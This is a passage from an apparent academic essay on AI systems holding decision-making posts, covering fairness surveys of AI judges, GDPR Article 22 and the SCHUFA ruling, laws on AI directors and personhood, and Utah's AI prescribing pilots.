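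The empty sentence about applicable regulations also raised ratings, by about a third of a point, although any public agency is supposed to follow the regulations. Because the researchers wrote all the letters themselves, an agency can't learn from the experiment whether its own AI would explain its decisions truthfully.

### A judge who barely looks at the file

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested what happens when a person stays in the decision chain. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, the decider was a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to an NJB seminar notice of the same title.

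People again thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the review was minimal. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) similarly found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated judges who worked with an AI about as highly as judges who worked alone.

So the public might be satisfied with a caseworker who glances at each file for a few seconds before signing the AI's letter, but neither Susienka nor Baum and colleagues would be. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

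The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that people mainly doubt the AI's accuracy and thoroughness, because a judge who barely looks at a case can do little to improve either. Participants may overestimate what a quick look achieves, or they may want a human in the role for a reason the earlier questions didn't cover.

The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. People who have less confidence in judges may be less reassured by a judge's involvement, though this is only a guess.

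### Applying rules and making moral decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported an early result, which its title states. The usual explanation is that people think moral judgment needs a human mind that can understand a situation and feel compassion. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) suspected that the aversion depends on the AI's role. They distinguish setting moral rules, for example on how a clothing company may treat its workers, from checking that suppliers follow them, which they call moral compliance.

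In four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing its ethical rules, although breaking them could be profitable. They then said how willing they were to buy from the company. (In the bank study, the score also included how appropriate they thought the arrangement was.) The average scores, out of 7, were:

| Participants | Company | AI in charge | Human in charge |
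|---|---|---|---|
| 259 recruited online | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 396 students in Australia | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| The same students | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 299 recruited online | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 601 recruited online | Athletic shoes, nothing known against the decider | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| The same 601 | Athletic shoes, decider had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

(Each student read about only one product, and each of the 601 read only one version of the story.)

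Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI did better because people don't expect it to have ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants suspected the human of such motives much more than the AI. The study with 601 participants was meant to test this explanation. If the AI's advantage came from this lack of suspicion, it should have disappeared once people learned that the AI, like the human, had already put profit before ethics. But scores fell by about the same amount for both, and the AI stayed 0.3 points ahead. Participants who had read about the misconduct still suspected the human more, so the test neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

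In the last study, which compared the two roles directly, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. The average answer was 46.9 when the job was to apply rules that the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to work out what the rules should be. When participants explained their answers, 35 per cent of those who read about applying rules mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who read about making rules.

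People objected less to an AI that applies rules, but they didn't prefer it, since the average of 46.9 is close to an even split. The text in the earlier studies had mentioned executives or their pay, so the AI may have looked good mainly by comparison with a person who stood to gain from cheating. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite Castelo's finding that people lean towards algorithms where they expect officials to be corrupt.

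The participants found the same AI more acceptable in one role than in the other, so they weren't judging it only by what kind of thing it is. Standing or agency may still matter to them, since they may think that making moral rules requires a moral agent and that applying them doesn't. A benefits caseworker does some of each when she checks whether a claimant filed his form on time and decides whether his pain makes him "unable to work". The participants were also judging as customers, whereas a claimant has to live with the decision.

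### Whom people blame

People blame computers, although Alrawashdeh compared accusing a computer of violating someone's rights to accusing a heart attack of doing so. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, cite earlier research in which people blamed AI systems more than simpler machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans. In three studies of their own, they asked 1,153 participants how much blame belonged to an AI that had caused harm, to its developers and to its users.

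Participants blamed the developers more if the AI's decision seemed unfair, and the users more if it seemed harmful. Neither made much difference to how much they blamed the AI. A simple explanation from the AI had no effect on blame, although some legal scholars and computer scientists hope that AI systems that explain themselves will make it easier to hold humans responsible. If the explanation revealed that the AI had discriminated by race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but they did not blame the AI more.

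In a study by Lima and colleagues, how much people blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought so blamed it as much as the humans, and the rest didn't blame it. This finding rests partly on what participants wrote in their own words, because the researchers tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed and failed.

Participants blamed both developers and users heavily, which suggests that victims of an AI's mistakes will find people to blame. But Matthias's responsibility gap is about whether anyone deserves the blame, and we can't learn that from a survey. The findings may also be out of date, because many more people use AI every day now than in 2023.

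### What a fairness rating can establish

Nearly all participants in these experiments were bystanders. Someone who has just lost a benefit might care much more about who made the decision, or might care only about the money. The main samples come from the United States, Germany and Australia, and results could differ in countries with less trustworthy courts.

Even a perfect survey would measure only how fair a decision seems. The slave with a kind master might tell an interviewer that he treats her fairly, but she would still be at his mercy. Chen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that people may believe robot judges are fair when they are not, and imagine long hearings that never change the outcome and soothing but untrue explanations. The empty sentence in the German letters suggests that such tactics could work. So a survey in which defendants didn't mind an AI judge would not disprove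 Susienka's claim that a defendant is owed a judge who feels the weight of the sentence.

Surveys are more relevant to arguments that depend on what the public thinks. Volokh admits that if people refuse to accept AI judges, that may be reason enough not to have them, and Tamez and Symons say that a judge's dignity depends partly on public respect. The fairness gap supports both points, though less strongly if hearings and good explanations can close it. The experiments can also help an agency that has decided, on other grounds, that it may use an AI, because they show which parts of a procedure people respond to.

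Attitudes may change with familiarity. The first robot court experiments ran in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Chen and colleagues expected that the gap might shrink or even reverse as people saw algorithms perform better, but the studies published in 2026 still found a gap when nobody reviewed the AI's decisions. Henning and Langenbach mention earlier studies in which people preferred automated decisions, such as in traffic control and university admissions. If people have a right to a human decision, though, they presumably don't lose it by getting used to machines.

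### Language models as judges

People who trust an AI to enforce rules assume that it will apply them strictly. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges but precedent did not, whereas GPT-4o, like a group of students before it, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

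They think GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. In a passage quoted by Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. The second argument is weak. Experienced judges are better than students at many things, but they may still be wrong to let a likeable defendant sway them. The sample was also small, with about eight judges for each version of the case.

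Posner has since described another experiment, this one on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI again followed the rules.

Somewhat newer models behave similarly. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rules against what seemed just in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what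 a judge would decide, made them only somewhat more flexible.

Suppose a man files his benefits claim three days late because he was in hospital. A human caseworker might weigh the deadline against his reason for missing it. These results suggest that an AI's decision would depend largely on whether its instructions mentioned the law or justice, so whoever wrote them would have decided his case, and everyone else's, in advance. The models also varied much less than the humans from one decision to the next. That protects claimants from a caseworker's bad mood, but it also means another attempt would probably end the same way.

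Developers have already replaced all three models, and newer ones may be better at balancing rules and circumstances. A model that applies rules strictly and ignores how likeable a defendant is may still respond to other details that shouldn't matter. *LLMs on Trial* (2026) tested 16 models on 177,100 case descriptions, changing details to see whether the decisions changed too, and found that unfairness was widespread and systematic.

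Models also differ from one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were advising rather than judging, but an agency that chooses between two AI suppliers may likewise be choosing how to treat its claimants, perhaps without knowing it.

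## Laws that reserve posts for human beings

Laws that reserve posts for human beings are some evidence of what societies think an AI lacks, because a legislature that decides who may hold a post also has to decide, at least roughly, what the post requires. But legislators may vote for the same rule for different reasons. They may think an AI would decide badly, couldn't answer for its decisions, would offend the dignity of the people it decided about, or lacks the moral standing the post calls for.

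We can tell these reasons apart by asking what would make the rule unnecessary. A rule meant to ensure good decisions should be dropped once an AI decides as well as a human. A rule meant to ensure that someone is answerable could be dropped if somebody else reliably answered for the AI, and one based on moral standing could be dropped if the AI turned out to be sentient. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove the need for a rule that protects dignity, though people might be free to waive it.

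Some rules are consistent with all of these reasons. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 23 April 2026 Delaware has barred nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from being licensed as nurses or physicians and from using those titles. The ban on titles probably has the simpler purpose of stopping patients from thinking a human is treating them. Reserving the licence for humans doesn't necessarily reserve the work for them, since Utah's pilots let an AI prescribe without making it a doctor.

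### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The best-known rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives a right to the person a decision is about and doesn't mention posts. Under the regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, people can refuse to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned relying on automated profiling alone for certain decisions about human conduct.

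The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records, must meet stricter conditions.

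Suppose the man with the bad back lives in an EU country. Refusing him disability benefit plainly has legal effects. But his parliament could authorise the agency to automate such decisions, much as the British Act of 1998 does, if it provided safeguards and could show a substantial public interest in using his medical records. So the right may protect him least against the state, the one decision-maker he can't avoid by going elsewhere.

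The exceptions also make it hard to read Article 22 as a rule about dignity alone. The exception for consent fits that reading, because even Susienka would let people choose an AI. The exception for contracts fits less well, because a bank's convenience is a weak justification for an affront to someone's dignity. The remaining safeguards, a person who can step in and a chance to contest the result, are better suited to correcting mistakes and making someone answerable for them than to protecting dignity.

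Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a caseworker signs the AI's letters without opening the files, the decision is therefore still solely automated. The public seems to apply a less strict standard, since participants in the experiments by Chen and colleagues were satisfied with a judge who barely looked at the file.

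The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

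The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might have no right to an explanation from either the lender or SCHUFA. The lender could say that a human made the decision, and it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but could say that it hadn't made the decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, which is stronger than the right to opt out that Shany describes.

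The judgment separates making a decision from having the power to make it. Suppose a contractor's AI scores each claimant's ability to work, and caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 60. The contractor has no power in Hohfeld's sense, because its score neither grants nor removes a benefit, but the contractor may still be making the decision under Article 22.

The Court didn't set a threshold for "strongly". If a caseworker follows the score in 98 of 100 cases, she may be deferring to it, or she may have read every file and found that the score was usually right.

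In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change in the other direction, which would let a company relying on the contract exception automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### A right that governments endorse in different forms

At the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, *The right to human decision* compared proposals from around the world. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of the right, and governments that have done so rule most of the world's population. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which bind nobody. The comparison finds three main forms, which would give the man with the bad back quite different things:

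- Under a right to contest, the AI can refuse his claim, but he can then ask a human to review the refusal.
- Under a right to opt out, he can ask for a human caseworker from the start.
- Under a right to exclude machines, the agency may not use AI for claims like his, whatever he would prefer.

A right to contest an AI's decision makes most sense if the worry is mistakes or having someone to answer for them. A right to opt out suits a concern for dignity, because it leaves the choice to the person whose dignity is at stake. But if the AI replies in five minutes and a human takes five months, a man waiting for money he needs can't really choose. Banning machines altogether is harder to justify for his sake, since it overrides his wishes. A ban would have to protect something he can't waive, such as the public's interest in having judges who answer for their rulings.

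According to the comparison, the line between a human decision and an AI decision is also often unclear, as with SCHUFA's score, and will blur further as deciders combine the two. No one could enforce a right to exclude machines without first settling whether the contractor's score counts as a machine decision.

Huq looked for a general justification of the right to a human decision and didn't find one. Shany asks whether it is becoming a human right in international law. To count as one, it would have to belong to everyone, without anyone losing it through their status or conduct, and states would have to protect it, including against companies. Shany thinks that new human rights tend to win recognition when their supporters have moral reasons, an analysis of the problem the right would solve, and broad political support.

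He finds many moral reasons in the documents behind existing laws, including fear of arbitrary power, lack of accountability, discrimination, the exclusion of people from decisions about themselves, and the indignity of being judged by one's "data shadows". He admits that lawmakers seldom claim broad international support for the right, but he expects this to change as the right spreads. By the end of 2023, an African Union convention containing the right was in force, and 31 states had ratified an updated Council of Europe convention, which needs 38 ratifications to take effect.

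The spread of the right is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texts differ on what people are owed. The Council of Europe's version protects people from significant automated decisions made without "having his or her views taken into consideration". An AI that read a claimant's objections and responded to them might satisfy this, at least if considering someone's views doesn't require a mind. Chinese law lets people demand an explanation and reject a purely automated decision. Shany acknowledges that the types of decision covered and the amount of human involvement required still vary, but governments that use the same name for the right may also disagree about what it is.

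In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the Oxford labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the aims people have had for that right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would stop relying on a human in the loop, someone who takes part in each decision, and look for ways to involve people before, after and above the loop. In a benefits agency, for example, claimants might help choose the criteria before the AI started work, a tribunal might hear appeals afterwards, and an independent body might have the power to withdraw the system.

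The probation officers' overrides give some support to his argument about accuracy, though less when the records are mistaken, as Catherine Taylor's were. On dignity, Susienka would say that agencies have failed to honour the right, and a regulator who oversees the system never meets the man with the bad back.

Adams-Prassl and Shany disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A right to contest a decision involves a human after the loop, and Shany counts it as a version of the right to a human decision. They disagree mainly about whether to build on the existing right or focus on other forms of human involvement.

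### Directors who must be natural persons

Company law reserves posts for human beings more directly. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person. British law requires at least one of a company's directors to be a natural person, and lets other companies fill the remaining seats.

These rules were written before any AI could have sat on a board, and they exclude companies too. A company is a legal person, so legal personhood alone doesn't qualify someone for the post. Lawmakers probably wanted someone whom a court could question, disqualify or imprison. The British rule suggests that one such person on the board may be enough.

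India's rule is as strict as Delaware's. Jain's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* (2026) finds obstacles in both the wording of the Companies Act and the duties of directors. The Act says that a board must consist "only of individuals", that at least one of them must live in India for 182 days, and that each needs an identification number tied to the national identity system. Parliament could easily amend these requirements, but the duties would be harder to adapt. Directors must act in good faith, which Jain takes to be a state of actual honesty, and must exercise independent judgment, which he thinks requires deliberation of one's own.

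Under Indian criminal law, when a company commits a crime that requires intent, courts attribute to it the intent of the people who direct it. Some offences can also send the responsible officer to prison. Jain argues that if that officer were an AI, there would be no mind to examine and nobody to imprison, so appointing one would create a "vacuum" in place of accountability.

This argument is persuasive about an AI that runs a company alone or replaces the officer responsible for complying with the law. It is less persuasive about one AI on a board of seven, because the other six directors would keep their duties and could still go to prison. Jain also says that an AI can't avoid conflicts of interest because it has no interests, and that any bias comes from the people who built or trained it. But if an AI director keeps recommending services from the company that supplied it, shareholders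 have much the same complaint whether the interest belongs to the AI or to that company.

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes letting AI systems sit on boards as a minority of independent directors. In a review, *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Heminway (2026) explains that Li wants to remedy the faults of all-human boards, such as directors who put their own interests first or are less independent than they seem. An AI director would be "between a human fiduciary and a tool".

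Li accepts that the law would have to drop the natural-person rule. She would replace it with a minimum number of human directors, limit the AI's term, and give shareholders a right to sue it. A court would ask whether the AI's decisions and the information it gave met established standards of conduct, rather than whether it was honest. This avoids Jain's difficulty about good faith but changes the duty, because a human director who meets those standards while secretly working for a rival has still betrayed the company.

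Being in the minority might not limit the AI much. Suppose two of a board's seven directors are AI systems. The five humans vote 3 to 2 in favour of a merger, but both AIs vote against it, so it fails 4 to 3. If the AIs run on the same model, they will probably vote together, so one system decides whenever the humans split this way. The two humans who voted against the merger can explain their own votes, but not why a proposal most of the humans supported has failed. Heminway doubts that boards are ready for this, but points out that directors already rely on AI tools and asks how different that is.

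### State bills on AI personhood

Lawmakers in several American states want to deny AI legal personhood. The most explicit bill, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and deny them any form of legal personhood. A separate section would bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. Other sections would stop AI from marrying, owning property or bearing liability. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the AI caused, and the developer could be liable if the AI was defective.

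The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings for *House Bill 469* in October and November 2025, but the bill isn't law. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and would probably miss its December deadline.

Missouri considered a close copy. *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, from the Missouri House of Representatives, records that a committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The bill died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026, according to Ungovr, a website that tracks state law.

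Tennessee passed a shorter law in April 2026, after a House vote of 93 to 2. FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, software or any type of machine. The law bars an AI from a post only where another statute reserves that post for a "person".

Kentucky's proposal is more recent and has a narrower aim. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, announced that she would introduce a bill to confirm that AI isn't a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill is meant to keep people from escaping responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). The legislature next meets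 in regular session in January 2027. A law with this aim doesn't need a theory of what AI is, because a man who tells an AI agent to empty his aunt's bank account is guilty of theft whether or not the agent feels anything.

Supporters of these bills mostly talk about who is answerable. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told NPR, "It is the human responsible before the court" (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). Oklahoma's sponsor worried that companies would blame their self-driving cars for crashes (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

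Some supporters also appeal to dignity or religion. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Claggett bases the difference between people and AI on the belief that God made humans in his own image. In the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026), the president of a Missouri group called Freedom Principle testified that denying AI "corporate authority" would keep such roles for people, whose dignity the law should protect. In the same document, an opponent, Sarah Berry, called the bill "legally unnecessary" because the law already treats AI as a tool and holds humans liable for it. Her objection has some force for company directors, wherever the law already requires them to be natural persons.

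### Whether the ban on office follows from the declaration

Officials in Ohio and Missouri present the ban on AIs holding company office as a consequence of the declaration that AI is not sentient. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyses bills for legislators, writes that the bill declares AI nonsentient and that "as such" an AI may not be an officer, director or manager. The Missouri summary links the two provisions with "as a result".

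The ban doesn't follow, because sentience isn't what qualifies someone for the post. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University came close to saying this to the Ohio committee. Evans reports that Scott said animals are sentient but are not "rational decision makers on matters of importance", and suggested that the bill refer instead to consciousness, which he thinks involves reflection and self-awareness. But those aren't enough to qualify someone for the post either, since even a seven-year-old has some of both.

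It is also unclear why the post would require sentience. The Ohio bill would forbid AI to own property as well, yet companies own property without being sentient. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) states that companies may count as persons for some purposes and AI may not, so sentience can't be what separates them.

One could repair the argument with help from Sparrow, who thinks that punishment has to make the offender suffer:

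1. A company director must be someone whom a court can punish.
2. A court can punish only a being that can suffer.
3. An AI can't suffer.
4. So an AI can't be a company director.

This version is valid, but the second premise is doubtful, because courts regularly fine companies. The argument also makes the ban depend on an open question about AI. Tony Rost criticises these bills in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He proposes that legislatures reconsider their declarations about AI consciousness after a period such as ten years. He overstates the problem when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them, but few legislators look for old definitions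 to repeal.

If the Ohio bill bans AIs from boards so that board members can be held answerable for their decisions, Ohio could delete every reference to sentience and keep the ban, even if an AI turned out to be sentient. Under another section of the bill, an AI can't bear liability, which is a more direct reason to keep it off a board than the declaration about sentience.

The more direct reason, however, is partly circular. An AI can't pay damages under the bill because the bill forbids it to own anything, and a legislature could change that by letting it hold money. A legislature couldn't so easily make an AI a fitting target for blame, or make prison matter to it. So the best case for the ban concerns the parts of a director's accountability that no legislature can create by statute.

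The ban would ensure that a human can be blamed for a decision, but not that a human makes it. A company could validly appoint a director who always votes as an AI advises. The bill has no equivalent of Article 22's test of whether the human did anything. It also doesn't reserve posts like the caseworker's, because a caseworker isn't a director or manager. An Ohio agency could let an AI refuse the man his benefit, as long as the agency maintained what the bill calls "proper oversight".

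Delaware officials share this concern about answerability but reach the opposite conclusion. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the AI firm Norm Ai argue that giving an AI a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the secretary of state would run the scheme and Norm Ai is building it, which is a reason to read their case carefully but doesn't refute it.

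Under the Delaware proposal described in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, an AI agent would direct the company in place of a human manager, and the company could own property and be a party to lawsuits. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep enough money in it, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using the company for fraud. These companies could operate only in a trial programme under a supervisory committee. The plan was still going ahead in late October 2026, according to Heminway.

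Delaware and Ohio are providing for different parts of answerability. Suppose an AIC runs a care home and wrongly evicts a resident. Under Delaware's scheme, she could sue a company that had money to pay her, and the committee might be able to remove the AI. But if the member had funded the company properly and had no reason to expect the mistake, the resident might have nobody to blame, and the member might itself be a company. In Ohio, the home would need a human director. The resident could ask him for an explanation, though he might know no more about the eviction than she did.

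## AI systems already placed in human posts

In a pilot programme that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health, whose app treats acne, chooses medicines for patients. A doctor is the official prescriber, but she may never read some of the patients' files. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can get a first prescription without visiting a doctor. The AI uses the patient's medical details and photographs of her face to choose from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

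Utah's legislature made this possible in 2024 by creating an office for AI policy. The office can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In Nolla's case, oversight loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
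3. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes some details differently. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must match the doctors' judgment at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as the rule that excludes pregnant patients. In the last stage, the checks are monthly and cover at least a tenth of prescriptions.

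### Who prescribes

From the second stage, the AI decides what the patient gets, but it receives no title. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence. A pharmacist with a question can call a clinician at the company, and a patient can ask to consult a doctor for free at any time. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money.

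Utah says it hasn't licensed any AI company to practise medicine. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed when he discussed an earlier Utah pilot with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), saying that the state is "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever anyone calls it. Both are partly right, because the AI has a doctor's power to choose a treatment but not the title or the liability.

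It is less clear who holds the normative power. A prescription permits a pharmacist to dispense a drug she otherwise couldn't. One can say that the AI gives this permission, or that the doctor gives it in advance by accepting the rules the AI follows, much as the Secretary of State makes British benefits decisions through a computer. Which of them counts as the prescriber may matter in court. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether federal law, which Utah can't waive, allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. If it doesn't, the doctor must count as the prescriber for the pilot to be lawful.

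### What the schedule tests

The three stages mainly test whether doctors agree with the AI. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations. Agreement is a weaker test than Volokh's contest, in which the experts don't know which work is the machine's. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may approve a cream that she wouldn't have picked herself. Agreement also can't show that the AI is better than doctors, because every disagreement counts against the AI, even when the AI is right.

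Small samples are a further problem. Suppose the AI makes no serious mistakes with its first 100 patients. Its true rate of serious mistakes could still be 3 per cent, since a system with that rate would make none in 100 cases about one time in twenty. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the same reasoning gives a rate of 0.6 per cent.

Sampling catches even less. If the AI later issues 5,000 prescriptions a year and ten are seriously wrong, a doctor who reads a random tenth will see one of the ten on average, and about a third of the time will see none. The state also requires a full review whenever someone reports harm, which should catch some of the others. But reviewing prescriptions won't find patients the AI wrongly turned away, so the state also needs the figures it collects on how often the AI passes cases to a human.

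No stage of the pilot tests whether the doctor can answer for a prescription she hasn't read. Baum and colleagues would still hold her answerable, because she had a chance to take precautions. That seems fair for acne cream, but because so little is at stake, we can't learn much from the pilot about other posts. The state is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Susienka's argument is about decisions that could change someone's life, so she could accept everything that happens in this pilot.

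### The doctors who objected

The earlier pilot that Bressman discussed uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions a doctor has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking officials to suspend it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained about how late it had learned of the agreement.

The officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. The first point is true but doesn't answer the board's worry about an AI renewing prescriptions without enough clinical oversight, because the plan was always to reduce that oversight in later phases.

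The state has since changed some of the terms. Members of the board now meet regularly with officials to discuss new proposals. Doctronic's AI originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to move to the second phase, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. The lists in these pilots include as many as 200 medicines, so a total of 250 might have meant little more than one prescription per medicine.

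According to Drug Topics (2026), the AI will decide alone in the later phases, but a Doctronic doctor will still be the listed prescriber. The company has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring the system. It also obliges the company to cover any claims against the two state bodies that let the AI into the post by waiving the rule.

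The doctor who first prescribed the medicine also drops out of the decision chain, although nobody has replaced her. She may not know that an AI has renewed the prescription, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell her (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), though the renewal appears in a database that her software may be able to search. She knows why she chose the drug, and a renewal request used to give her a chance to reconsider. She loses that chance even if the AI agrees with the reviewing doctors every time.

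### Titles without power

In 2014 a Hong Kong venture fund announced that it had given a program called VITAL a seat on its board. According to Jain, the managing partner said that the firm wouldn't invest without VITAL's approval. If that was true, the program had a veto over investments, which most individual directors don't have.

But it was a veto only as long as the partners chose to respect it. Software isn't a legal person, so VITAL presumably wasn't a director in law, and an investment made against its advice would have been valid. In Hohfeld's terms, the partners had imposed a rule on themselves and VITAL had no power. A human director whose colleagues ignored her could at least record her dissent, resign, or go to court. A decade later, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi company, gave an AI called Aiden Insight a more modest role as a board observer without a vote.

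In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would handle public procurement and rid it of corruption. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so by its wording Diella received only the title and the duties went to Rama.

Diella could still gain power in practice, for example if it scored companies' bids and officials always chose the highest score. Its power would come from the officials' deference, and it would have just as much if nobody called it a minister. The title might even do harm, because a company that lost a contract might complain about the "minister" instead of questioning Rama and the officials. Schmitz and Bryson's ethics sink, an overlooked responsibility gap, is easier to create if the AI has a human-sounding job.

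### Power without a title

Many AI systems have the opposite combination. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use such systems every day. Their paper, *From Tool to Agent*, distinguishes three roles by who makes the decision and who has to answer for it.

Six doctors used AI as an assistant that flagged anomalies on scans or suggested diagnoses, and the doctors made the final decision. Five bank employees worked with AI as an arbiter that approved or refused loans and left them to tell the customer. For the other five, AI was in effect a manager that assigned shifts or made recommendations people were expected to follow.

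The bank employees had the hardest position to defend. One said of customers who had been turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed important facts, but they had little opportunity to add them or change the result.

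These employees resemble Elish's moral crumple zones, except that nothing has to go wrong first. They have to defend the system whenever it refuses someone, even if the refusal is correct.

Lee and colleagues recommend two remedies. The first is an explanation that the employee can pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different answer. Sparrow and Flenady would add that she can't give it as her own reason unless she can vouch for it. The second is a way to correct the decision when the system has missed something, which returns part of the decision to the employee. Huq would expect her to make some good decisions worse, but he would have less reason to worry if she could only add facts missing from the file.

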